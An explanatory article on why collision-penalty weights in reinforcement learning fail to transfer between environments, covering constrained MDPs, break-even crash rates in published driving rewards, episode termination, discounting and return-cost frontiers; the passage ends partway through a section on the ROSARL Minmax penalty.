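# Why collision penalties in reinforcement learning do not transfer between environments

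## Collision penalties and safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its total. When engineers train machines that can hit things, such as mobile robots and cars, the simplest way to discourage collisions is a collision penalty, a fixed amount subtracted from the score each time the machine collides. Designers usually choose the amount by trying values in one setting, and it often fails in the next. A penalty that produced a careful robot in one building can produce a reckless robot in another, or one that does not move.

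For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the *agent* is the program that controls the robot. The *environment* is the world it acts in, which includes the floor plan, the shelves, the people walking between them, the way the wheels respond to commands, the places where the robot starts, and the rules that decide when a run is over. At each small time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*, such as braking or turning left. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training is a search for a good policy.

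The *reward* is the number that the agent receives after each action. Say that the robot earns 10 points for every parcel it delivers and nothing otherwise. One run from start to finish, here a working shift, is an *episode*, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*. People move unpredictably and a policy may itself involve chance, so what the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, meaning the average over many shifts. Many algorithms also use a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once more for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, 10 points that arrive 100 steps from now count for about 3.7. In symbols, the expected return of a policy π is

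J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over episodes. Setting γ = 1 gives the plain sum. Researchers call the whole package of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next a *Markov decision process*. It helps to keep the reward apart from the rest, because a designer can attach many different rewards to the same warehouse.

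### The penalised reward

So far a robot that runs into a shelf loses only the time it takes to back away. To change that, let c be 1 at any step on which the robot collides and 0 at every other step. The designer then replaces the reward r with

r − w·c

where w, the *penalty weight*, is a fixed positive number. Added up over an episode, this becomes J_R(π) − w·J_C(π), where J_C(π) is the expected number of collisions, discounted in the same way as the rewards. The weight works as an exchange rate. If a parcel pays 10 points, w = 50 means that one collision costs as much as five parcels bring in. The agent receives only the result of the subtraction. At w = 10, a step on which the robot delivers a parcel and clips a shelf yields exactly 0, the same as a step on which nothing happens.

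The designer has to decide what c should measure and then choose w. A scrape along a shelf might or might not count the same as running into a person. A robot that leans against a wall for twenty steps might be penalized once or twenty times. The designer could also use separate weights for people and shelves, but would then have more numbers to set.

Two things can go wrong with the choice of w, and the following example, with invented figures, illustrates both. The robot can choose from only three policies, and there is no discounting.

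| Policy | Parcels per shift | Collisions per shift | Return at w = 10 | Return at w = 100 | Return at w = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 5 | 450 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Careful | 40 | 1 | 390 | 300 | −100 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 10 the fast policy has the highest return, so a well-trained agent will hit something five times a shift. At w = 500 even careful driving has a negative return, so the best policy is to stay at the dock. In both cases the agent has found the best policy for the reward it was given. Any weight between 25 and 400 would have produced the careful robot, but calculating that range requires the parcel and collision figures for each policy, which a designer rarely has in advance.

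### The constrained problem

A designer can also keep collisions out of the reward altogether. The signal c then becomes a *cost*, which the algorithm counts separately, and the designer sets a ceiling on it:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the *cost limit*. In the invented warehouse, a limit of one collision per shift selects the careful policy without the designer having to choose a weight. This set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) cites Altman (1999) for the theory. Its version allows several costs, each with its own limit, so a company could tolerate one scraped shelf per shift and set a far lower limit for collisions with people.

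The designer still has to define c, and now has to choose d in place of w. The limit d is in collisions per shift, which a warehouse manager could discuss without knowing the reward. The weight w is in points per collision, so it is meaningful only relative to the points for a parcel. If the designer doubles the points for every parcel, w has to double to keep the same balance, while d can stay the same.

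The limit d applies to an average, so a policy that goes 99 shifts without a collision and has a hundred on the next one meets a limit of one per shift. Achiam and colleagues discount costs just as they discount rewards, so a collision late in an episode counts for less than an early one, and d is a plain count of collisions only when γ = 1. Many algorithms for the constrained problem still use a weight, which they adjust during training until the limit holds.

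Problems of this kind are a large part of *safe reinforcement learning*, which became a field of its own for two reasons. First, Achiam and colleagues argue that in many applications it is easier to specify a reward together with constraints than to get all of the desired behaviour from the reward alone. Second, standard algorithms let the agent try any behaviour during training, so long as its performance improves. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, might damage itself, wreck the equipment around it or hurt someone nearby. A collision penalty offers little protection during training because the agent ordinarily learns from the penalty by colliding, which may not matter in a simulator but does on a factory floor.

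Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms were also built to maximise a single number, with no obvious way to impose a limit. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can solve the constrained problem exactly when there are few states and the designer knows how the environment behaves, but it is not practical for a neural network that steers a robot with many joints. Achiam and colleagues described their algorithm as the first general-purpose method of its type to guarantee that the policy nearly satisfies the constraints at every update during training. García and Fernández had already published a broad survey of safety in reinforcement learning in 2015, and Bista's general textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now covers the subject alongside multi-agent and hierarchical learning.

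### Transferring a weight and transferring a policy

Suppose w = 100 worked well in the warehouse, and the company now wants a delivery robot for a hospital. The company could carry over two different things.

Copying the trained policy and running it in the hospital corridors is *transfer of a policy*. If the robot then bumps into beds, it is probably because it never encountered one in training, and the question is how well learned behaviour generalises to unfamiliar surroundings.

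Or it could copy only the number 100 into the reward and train a new policy in the hospital from scratch. This is *transfer of a weight*, the subject here. The new agent gets as much practice among the beds as it needs, so unfamiliarity cannot explain a bad result if training succeeds. If the robot still collides too often or never leaves its dock, it does so because that behaviour earns the highest penalised return in that building.

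Continuing with invented figures, suppose that in the hospital fast driving delivers 30 parcels with 10 collisions, and careful driving delivers 15 with 2. At w = 100 the returns are −700 and −50, so the robot does best by staying parked, which returns 0. In a large depot, fast driving might deliver 150 parcels with 6 collisions and careful driving 80 with 1. The returns are then 900 and 700, so the robot drives fast. The same weight therefore makes the robot drive carefully in one building, stay parked in the hospital and drive recklessly in the depot.

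*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a related kind of reuse as its main example. An engineer writes a reward for a robot that she expects to encounter only grass and dirt paths. The robot is later used in a place with lava, which the reward does not penalise, and the route with the highest reward runs through the lava. As with a transferred collision penalty, the reward stays the same and the robot works out a new way to maximise it in the new environment. The engineer's reward fails because it omits the hazard, whereas a reward with a transferred collision penalty includes the hazard but can still fail because of the penalty's size.

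### The "reward design problem"

Choosing w is a small case of the *reward design problem*. The idea goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), in which Singh, Lewis and Barto tried to explain why evolution would make some things rewarding to an animal and not others. They distinguished between the reward that an agent learns from and its *fitness*, which measures how well its life goes. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments.

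In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The two locations varied between environments. The agent gained fitness only on steps when it was not hungry, and it could not eat while thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties did so. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some other reward functions kept the agent from thirst far more of the time but gave it low fitness, because it spent too little time eating. Such an agent somewhat resembles a robot that avoids collisions by staying in its dock. The parallel is loose, because water mattered in this experiment only as a means to food, while avoiding injury is a goal in its own right.

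The 2009 paper does not contain the phrase "reward design problem". The same group developed the framework at greater length in a journal article, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, moved it from evolution to engineering under the name "optimal reward problem": the designer's objective is fixed, and the agent's reward is something the designer gets to choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later gave a formal definition under the name "reward design problem" and credited it to Singh's group. A compact recent version appears in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which traces the idea to the 2009 paper:

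R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))], over all candidate rewards R

In the formula, the learning procedure A uses a candidate reward R to train a policy in environment M. F then scores that policy on what the designer cares about. R* is a candidate reward whose policies score highest on average. For the delivery robot, the candidates are r − w·c with different values of w, and F might be how the company itself weighs parcels delivered against accidents.

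The formula depends on the environment M, so a reward that is best in one environment is best only for that environment, and the definition gives no reason to expect it to be best when M changes. Averaging over many environments, as Singh and colleagues did, finds the best compromise among them, which is not necessarily the best reward for any one building.

Much of the field has had little reason to worry about reward design. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) points out that most researchers report results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward already written, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether a project succeeds. In practice, designers still propose a reward, train a policy, look at what it does and revise the reward. Language models can now do much of this work, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative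 Reward Design* reports diminishing returns from repeated rounds, probably because most of the rewards the models write are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

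## How much collision risk a penalty weight accepts

At w = 100 in the invented warehouse, the fast policy and the parked robot both had a return of 0. The fast robot delivered ten parcels for each collision, so the 100 points it earned from the parcels were cancelled by the collision penalty. Every penalty weight has a break-even collision rate, at which working and standing still have the same return. A designer can calculate this rate before training and ask whether anyone would tolerate it. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) note in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a hand-set penalty is often hard to interpret. Expressing the penalty as a break-even rate gives it a concrete meaning.

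### The indifference point

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned the break-even rate into a test for the rewards that researchers give to self-driving cars. They took the idea from utility theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Suppose someone prefers outcome C to B and B to A. Then there is some probability p at which that person is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. Knox and colleagues let B be a car that stays parked, C a trip that reaches its destination, and A a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway. With G for the return of each,

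G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

The solution p is the *indifference point*, the share of trips that must succeed for driving to be worth as much as parking. To express it as a distance, Knox and colleagues count p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash and add the half trip that the car completes before crashing:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

If a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km trip and 0 for parking, a successful trip returns 100 and a crash halfway returns 50 − w. The first formula becomes 0 = 100p + (1 − p)(50 − w), which gives p/(1 − p) = (w − 50)/100 successful trips per crash. Adding the half trip driven before the crash gives w/100 trips, or one crash every w/10 km. A weight of 1,000 therefore accepts one crash every 100 km, meaning that a car with that record has the same average return as a parked one. Accepting no more than one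 crash per million kilometres requires a weight of at least ten million.

In this example the length of the trip cancels out, and only the reward per kilometre matters. Trip length does matter if the reward also penalises standing still. Suppose a parked car loses 100 points by the end of the episode. At w = 1,000, the same calculation gives a crash every 47.5 km. If the trips are 1 km long and the penalty for staying parked is still 100 points, it gives a crash every 8.6 km, because most of the benefit of each short trip comes from avoiding that penalty.

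The break-even rate is an upper limit on how often the best policy crashes. If parking returns 0 and the best policy drives at all, its return cannot be negative, so on average it crashes no more than once every w/10 km. It may crash much less often when driving carefully loses little reward. The careful warehouse robot had one collision per 40 parcels, although its penalty weight set the break-even rate at one per 10. A high limit still matters because the agent could crash that often in an environment where risky driving earns a lot of reward.

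### What published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. In one of the ten, collisions appear to be impossible. In seven of the other nine, a car that crashes halfway through every trip earns a higher return than one that stays parked. The table gives the returns Knox and colleagues calculated, slightly rounded.

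| Driving task | Penalty for a collision | Return if the car crashes halfway | Return if it stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original benchmark of the CARLA simulator | 0.00002 at full damage | 501 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 |
| Highway overtaking | 10 | about 670 | 0 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 |
| Town driving from camera images | 1 | 599 | 25 |
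| Town driving, pre-trained on human demonstrations | 100 for a vehicle or pedestrian | 16,900 | 0 |
| Racing video game | none | 532,980 | 0 |

Most of these penalties are small compared with the reward for ordinary driving. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway through a 1 km trip has already earned 500 points. The reward with the motion planner, however, fails mainly because it penalizes the car for every second spent below its desired speed, so a parked car keeps accumulating penalties until time runs out. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game.

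The calculations depend on assumed speeds and distances, such as a 1 km trip where a paper gave no length. Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall result. In most rows, the gap between crashing and parking is several times the collision penalty, which supports their expectation.

The other two rewards give parking a higher return than a guaranteed crash, but not by much. One comes from work by Isele and colleagues on crossing an intersection about 20 metres wide. The car loses 0.01 points at every step of 0.2 seconds, gains 1 for getting across and loses 10 for a collision. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds and returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of a successful crossing is p = 0.835. That is about five successful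 crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 km.

The second is LeTS-Drive, a system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, which comes to around 2,300 points at the system's average speed of about 1.35 m/s. Trips are only 40 metres long. A successful trip loses about 31 points and a parked car loses 120, so each successful trip is worth roughly 89 points more than staying put. About 26 such trips make up for one crash, so driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 1.02 km.

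Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers crash. Drivers aged 16 and 17 have the most crashes per kilometre of any age group, and the researchers multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of the same age. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, accepts a crash rate about 2,000 times that of the drunk teenager. The human figures are rough and include only crashes reported to the police, while the rewards also penalise minor knocks. But unreported crashes would have to outnumber reported ones by a factor of thousands to explain the difference.

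A designer can also start from a tolerable crash rate and calculate the penalty weight from it. If staying parked has a reward of 0, the weight is the reward per kilometre multiplied by the number of kilometres per crash. The CARLA reward gives 1,000 points per kilometre, so a limit of one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of a billion points. Someone still has to decide how much a kilometre of travel is worth relative to an injury. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing both in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, a reward in dollars would favour driving over parking until deaths exceeded one per 11.6 million km.

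### Learning under a realistic weight

One objection to penalties in the millions is that no agent could learn under them. With w = ten million in the worked example, a beginner that crashes once per kilometre loses nearly ten million points for each kilometre it drives. Staying parked scores better until the policy can drive a million kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues accept that an algorithm could correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous to use, and then never move again. Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues (2018) warn in *Reinforced Imitation* that mobile robots may similarly leave whole areas unexplored if the penalty is too high.

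Knox and colleagues reply that a lenient penalty is a poor solution, because the weight that stops a car from moving depends on how well the car currently drives. The penalty would have to rise anyway as the car improves. They propose setting the true collision weight to match the risk that people would accept on real roads. Training would start with a smaller weight and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. It could also begin from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

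This is still a proposal, and Knox and colleagues leave it to future research to show that agents can learn under such rewards. Even with a gradual schedule, once training nears the target, a simulator has to run for about a million kilometres to record a single crash, so the algorithm gets little data on the event that matters most.

### When a collision ends the episode

So far w has stood for everything an agent loses by colliding. In practice that loss also depends on settings outside the reward formula: whether a collision ends the episode, how strongly the algorithm discounts the future, how long a time step lasts, and how the program counts contact. Researchers often don't report these settings. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

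Suppose that a car is about to collide, and let V be the discounted return it can expect from the next step onward if the drive continues. If it avoids the collision, it receives the ordinary reward r for this step and can expect γV afterwards. If it collides and the episode ends, it receives r − w and nothing more. The difference is the effective penalty:

effective penalty = w + γV

If the episode had continued from an equally good position after the collision, the difference would have been only w. With w = 10 and γ = 0.99, a car that earns 1 point at every step for a very long time has V = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so it loses 10 + 99 = 109 points by crashing. A car that loses 1 point at every step has V = −100, so its effective penalty is 10 − 99 = −89, which means it gains 89 points by crashing.

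Some standard tasks penalize failure implicitly, because ending the episode forfeits future reward. Simulated walking robots often receive an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step before they fall over. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed it from several tasks because it implicitly encodes the safety goal. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is worth up to 100 points to a robot that stays upright, and a fall forfeits them even if the explicit penalty is zero. A large reward for reaching a goal has a similar effect. In the driving simulator *SceneFactory* (2026), a collision subtracts 6 points and ends the run, while reaching the goal adds 45. A car that crashes just short of its goal therefore ends up about 51 points worse off than if it had arrived, whereas a car with no chance of arriving would lose little more than 6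 points from the same crash.

In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) measured this effect, which they call a hidden collision penalty. They trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a walled track. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall and driving resumes, but standard learning algorithms calculate the return as if no reward followed the collision. On a simulated copy of the laboratory track, the written penalty was at most 3 points, because the weight of 10 multiplied a speed that could not exceed 0.3 in the reward's units. A car well clear of the walls could expect a return of about 26. Under the standard calculation, that return dropped almost to zero just before a collision, so most of the effective penalty came from the lost return and not from the written penalty.

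Honda and colleagues then counted the driving that follows a recovery, discounted for the time the recovery takes. Recovery lasted 38 steps on average, so the later driving kept 0.99³⁸, or 68%, of its value, and the drop shrank to about a third of the return. The hidden penalty also grows during training because V rises as the policy improves, so a constant w amounts to a heavier penalty at the end of training than at the start.

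Collision rates differed between versions trained with the same written penalty. On the laboratory track, 70% of test runs ended in a collision when training treated collisions as final. The rate was 100% when training treated recovery as instantaneous, which made the written penalty the only consequence of a collision. Counting the recovery time lowered the rate to 50%. It fell to 3% when Honda and colleagues also subtracted the average reward from every step, a technique that steadies learning.

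A higher effective penalty did not reliably reduce collisions here. Treating a collision as the end of the episode penalizes it most, yet this produced far more collisions than the complete method. Honda and colleagues found that the algorithm's estimates failed to follow the sudden drop in return just before a wall, where a fast car needs them to be accurate. Counting recovery time without the steadying technique also led to more collisions than the standard method on two longer circuits, so the treatment of episode endings cannot fully explain why the complete method had fewer collisions.

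The negative case has shaped the design of highway-env, a widely used driving simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of its documentation, forbids negative rewards because an agent that expects a negative return may cause a collision to end the episode early. The usual reward combines a speed term with a collision penalty, and the simulator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. (The parking task is an exception, with a reward based on minus the distance to the target position.)

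Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises V by up to 100 and the effective penalty for an episode-ending collision by up to 99. The documentation nevertheless justifies the rescaling on the ground that neither multiplying rewards nor adding a constant changes the best policy. The simulator needs its rule against negative rewards because adding a constant can change which policy is best.

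Hao (2026) may have run into this problem in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, where a simulated robot arm had to reach a target behind two pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and policies trained without an extra penalty for coming close to the pillars ended up with a collision rate of 100%. Hao gives no cause, but the reward may explain it. At every step the arm loses points for its distance from the target and another 0.05 for the time taken. Over a full episode of 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the time penalty alone adds up to about 3.2 points, sixteen times the 0.2-point penalty for a step in collision in the main experiments. An arm that cannot yet reach the target and collect the 5-point success bonus may therefore lose fewer points by crashing at once. Hao's solution was to let the arm pass through the pillars and carry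 on.

*ROSARL* (2023) analyses the same failure in small decision problems. If the penalty for an unsafe end state is too small, the best policy enters that state to avoid further step penalties. The penalty needed to prevent this depends on the size of the problem. A weight just large enough for a small building can therefore fail in a large one, where the robot accumulates more step penalties before it reaches its goal.

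Published collision weights are hard to compare because simulators handle collisions differently. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) gives each simulated car its own collision weight between 0 and 1, and a collision ends a car's run only if its weight is at least 0.5. At 10 m/s, cars with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 receive explicit penalties of 0.98 and 1.02. If both have 40 waypoints left, worth 0.25 points each, the second car also loses up to 10 points that the first can still earn, because its run ends. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides stops dead and stays in the scene as an obstacle for the others. It loses whatever it could have earned by moving on, even though its episode has not formally ended.

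### Discounting and the length of a time step

The discount factor alone can determine whether a car loses fewer points by crashing than by standing still. In *SceneFactory*, a car that stands still loses 0.05 points per step, and a run can last 1,500 steps. Without discounting, a car stuck for the whole run would lose 75 points, so it would lose far less by escaping through a collision, which has a 6-point penalty. With γ = 0.99, the penalties for standing still add up to only 5 points, so the collision is worse when only these two terms are counted.

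Discounting also weakens the penalty. A collision k steps ahead lowers the agent's current return by only w·γᵏ. This makes little difference if the car can still avoid the collision at the last moment, but a heavy or fast vehicle has to brake early, while the penalty is still discounted. As a rule of thumb, an agent takes about 1/(1 − γ) future steps into account, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

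The rule gives the horizon in steps, so its length in seconds depends on the time step. Most of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined used γ = 0.99, but their time steps ranged from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, which gave horizons from about 3.3 seconds to about 200. CIRL, the system in the table that starts from human demonstrations, used γ = 0.9 with steps of 0.1 seconds, so its horizon was one second. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 2.4 seconds to stop, and with CIRL's settings a collision that far ahead counts for only 8% of its written penalty. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as an aid to training and not as part of the driving task, so their crash rates do not reflect this reduction in the penalty.

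A hardware change can alter the horizon without anyone noticing. Suppose a company upgrades a robot from 10 decisions per second to 50 and keeps w = 100 and γ = 0.99. A collision two seconds ahead used to be 20 steps away and counted for 82 points. Now it is 100 steps away and counts for 37. If the robot also earns a fixed reward at every step, it collects that reward five times as often while the penalty for a collision stays the same. It then takes five times as many collisions per second to cancel out the reward.

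The designer can correct for this by choosing γ so that the horizon stays constant in seconds. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of rocket-style detonation engines, sets 1/(1 − γ) equal to the desired horizon divided by the length of a step. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) uses discount factors of 0.99, 0.998 and 0.9996 for a simulated pendulum with steps of 50, 10 and 2 milliseconds, which gives a horizon of five seconds in each case. The designer also has to scale any per-step reward in proportion to the step length. Even then, shorter steps may hurt learning, as they did on the pendulum. The pendulum paper attributes this to noisier estimates over longer sequences of actions.

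Thomas and colleagues derived a formula that shows how much the required penalty can change. They assume a predictable environment in which a crash follows within H steps once the agent has passed the point of no return. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent that crashes stays in the crashed state and pays C at every step from then on. The best policy always chooses safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

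Because the agent receives the penalty C at every step forever, the equivalent single penalty is C/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, that single penalty has to exceed about 10.6. If the robot makes decisions five times as often, H becomes 50 and the required penalty rises to about 65. Correcting γ to 0.998 and dividing the rewards per step by five brings it back to about 10.5. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller penalty may be enough in a particular environment.

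*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that in a predictable system where the agent can be certain of avoiding failure, some finite penalty is always large enough to make it do so, and any larger penalty works too. The threshold depends on the rewards, the discounting and how the system moves, and designers often cannot calculate it. On a real road every trip carries some risk, so raising the penalty far enough will keep the car parked.

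Discounting does not always have a large effect. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a test that varied both γ and the penalty for damage in SafeLife, a grid world where an agent has to find an exit without disturbing fragile patterns. The discount factor had only a weak effect on the overall score, while the penalty had a much larger one. Damage in that task usually follows as soon as the agent walks into a pattern, so discounting barely reduces the penalty. When a car has to brake seconds before an impact, the delay is longer and discounting reduces the penalty more.

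### Counting contact

The total penalty for a collision also depends on whether the program applies w once or at every step of contact. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that their robot stayed in a crashed state for four consecutive steps on average. They used a cost limit instead of a penalty and divided it by four, so a limit of 0.4 meant roughly 0.1 crashes per episode. With a penalty of w = 10 at every step, an average crash of that length would add up to a penalty of 40.

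The factor of four is specific to that robot and its surroundings. In a tight corner, the robot might need twenty steps to get free, and the total penalty for the same crash would be 200. Making decisions five times as often would also turn four steps of contact into twenty. When a collision ends the episode, the program applies the penalty w only once, however hard the robot is to free, but the agent also loses V if it is positive or avoids it if it is negative.

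In Hao's main experiments, the arm could pass through a pillar but lost 0.2 points for each step inside it. The pillars were 6 cm across during training, and the arm could move up to 5 cm per step, so at full speed it could cross one in a step or two and lose 0.2 to 0.4 points. It would lose as much from the time penalty alone by taking a detour of four to eight steps. A slower arm would have lost more points in the same collision because it would have spent more steps inside the pillar.

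Mixing per-step and per-event penalties in one reward can also distort the ranking of two hazards. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, which ends the episode, and 100 points for every step in which the car overlaps the opposite lane. A second in the opposite lane is ten steps, so its penalty before discounting is 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for a crash. At γ = 0.9, the ten lane penalties are worth about 651 points. A car that earns 60 points per step at 60 km/h has V = 600, so a crash also forfeits γV = 540 points of future reward, for a total loss of 640. With these figures, a car that can avoid another vehicle only by spending a full second in the opposite lane gets a slightly higher return by hitting it. If the swerve takes nine steps, its penalty is 613 points and swerving gives the higher return.

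## Why one weight gives different collision rates in different environments

Suppose that a robot can reach its destination by a detour, on which it never collides, or by a shortcut, on which it sometimes does. The shortcut saves time and so brings in ΔR more points per trip. On a share p of those trips, though, the robot hits something and loses w points. On average the shortcut is worth ΔR − w·p more than the detour, so the best policy takes it whenever

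w < ΔR/p

The threshold ΔR/p is the reward given up for each collision prevented. If the shortcut earns 2 points more than the detour and 2% of trips along it end in a collision, then taking the detour 100 times gives up 200 points and prevents two collisions, or 100 points per collision. The best policy therefore takes the detour when the weight is above 100 and the shortcut when it is below.

The table applies w = 120 to four invented environments. Environment D has no safe detour. Every trip there earns 10 points, even the most careful driving has a collision risk of 0.1, and the only alternative is to stay parked.

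| Environment | Gain in points (ΔR) | Collision risk (p) | Threshold (ΔR/p) | Best policy at w = 120 | Collisions per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.02 | 100 | Detour | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.02 | 300 | Shortcut | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0.005 | 400 | Shortcut | 0.5 |
| D | 10 (against parking) | 0.1 | 100 | Parked | 0 |

The shortcuts in A and B are equally dangerous, but the detour in B loses more reward, so the robot there takes the shortcut and has two collisions per 100 trips. The shortcut in C gains as much as the one in A and is a quarter as dangerous, so the robot uses it. It therefore has more collisions in C than in A, even though C is the safer building. In D, a trip earns 10 points but loses an average of at least 12 to collision penalties, so the robot makes no trips.

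No other weight does well everywhere. To prevent all collisions in A, B and C, the designer needs a weight above 400, but in D the robot moves only if the weight is below 100. If the company tolerates one collision per 100 trips, A needs a weight above 100 and B needs one above 300. The robot in C meets that limit at any weight, but above 400 it gives up a shortcut that was already safe enough. The robot in D meets the limit only if it stays parked.

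In the predictable systems that Massiani and colleagues studied, a weight far above every threshold works in theory. They still expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems during training. In an environment like D, a larger weight only makes parking more attractive.

### The weight as a slope

Most robots have far more than two possible policies. Let F(c) be the highest return any policy can achieve with at most c expected collisions. The graph of F is the *return-cost frontier*. F never falls as c grows, because any policy allowed under a strict limit is also allowed under a looser one.

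Suppose that the best policy for a weight w has return R* and d collisions. Any other policy, with return R and c collisions, must have a penalised return that is no higher:

R − w·c ≤ R* − w·d, or equivalently R ≤ R* + w·(c − d)

So every policy lies on or below a straight line of slope w that touches the frontier at d. Where the frontier is smooth, w equals its slope at that point. The inequality also implies that no policy with d or fewer collisions has a return above R*. Successful training with a fixed weight therefore solves a constrained problem, but the shape of the frontier determines the collision limit, not the designer.

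In the earlier example of the warehouse, the hospital and the depot, each building has only three policies, so its frontier has two slopes that matter: the points gained per extra collision in going from parked to careful driving, and from careful to fast. Careful driving is best when w lies between these two slopes.

| Building | Slope from parked to careful | Slope from careful to fast | Weights that give careful driving |
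|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 | 25 | 25 to 400 |
| Hospital | 75 | 18.75 | 18.75 to 75 |
| Depot | 800 | 140 | 140 to 800 |

The ranges for the hospital and the depot do not overlap, so no single weight produces careful driving in both. The weight of 100 that worked in the warehouse is too high for one and too low for the other.

A model with a continuous choice of speed shows what moves the slope. Say that a robot driving at v metres per second earns a·v points per shift and collides b·v² times. The penalised return is a·v − w·b·v², which is highest at v = a/(2wb). At that speed,

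collisions per shift = a²/(4w²b)

With a = 200, b = 1 and w = 100, the robot drives at 1 m/s and collides once per shift. In a more crowded building, b might be 4. With the same weight, the robot then drives at 0.25 m/s, collides once every four shifts and earns a quarter as much. Worn brakes or a slippery floor would also raise b, even in the same building. If b stays at 1 and a doubles to 400, because the parcels are worth more or the shelves stand closer together, the robot drives at 2 m/s and collides four times per shift.

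In this model, the slope of the frontier at c collisions is a/(2√(bc)). To keep the rate at one collision per shift, the designer would need a weight of 100 in the first building, 50 in the crowded one and 200 in the one where driving earns twice as much. The crowded building needs a smaller weight because any given weight slows the robot more there.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) uses the same slope to describe how restrictive a cost limit is. Where the frontier is steep, a slightly stricter limit reduces return a lot. In the paper's simulations, the measured frontiers have different slopes in different tasks and at different limits within one task.

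The same problem occurs outside robotics. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed coefficient on a requirement in deep learning sets a trade-off, which then determines how far the requirement is met. The coefficient has no meaning on its own, and it rarely carries over to another problem because its effect depends on the scale and shape of the functions involved. Finding a good one can take repeated training. In their example, a designer wants a neural network in which at least half of the parameters are zero, and a systematic search has to train the network seven times to find a coefficient that meets the target without removing too much. A robot designer who searches for a new weight in every building also has to train repeatedly, although some algorithms that treat the requirement as a constraint look for the coefficient during a single training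 run.

### A penalty calculated from the environment

If the right weight depends on the environment, a designer might be able to calculate it from the environment's properties. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse et al.) tries to do this for one goal, minimizing the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in either a safe goal or an unsafe state. The reward for each step lies between R_MIN and R_MAX, a range that has to include 0 for the formula below to work. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the usual reward with the *Minmax penalty*:

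R_unsafe = min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D/C}

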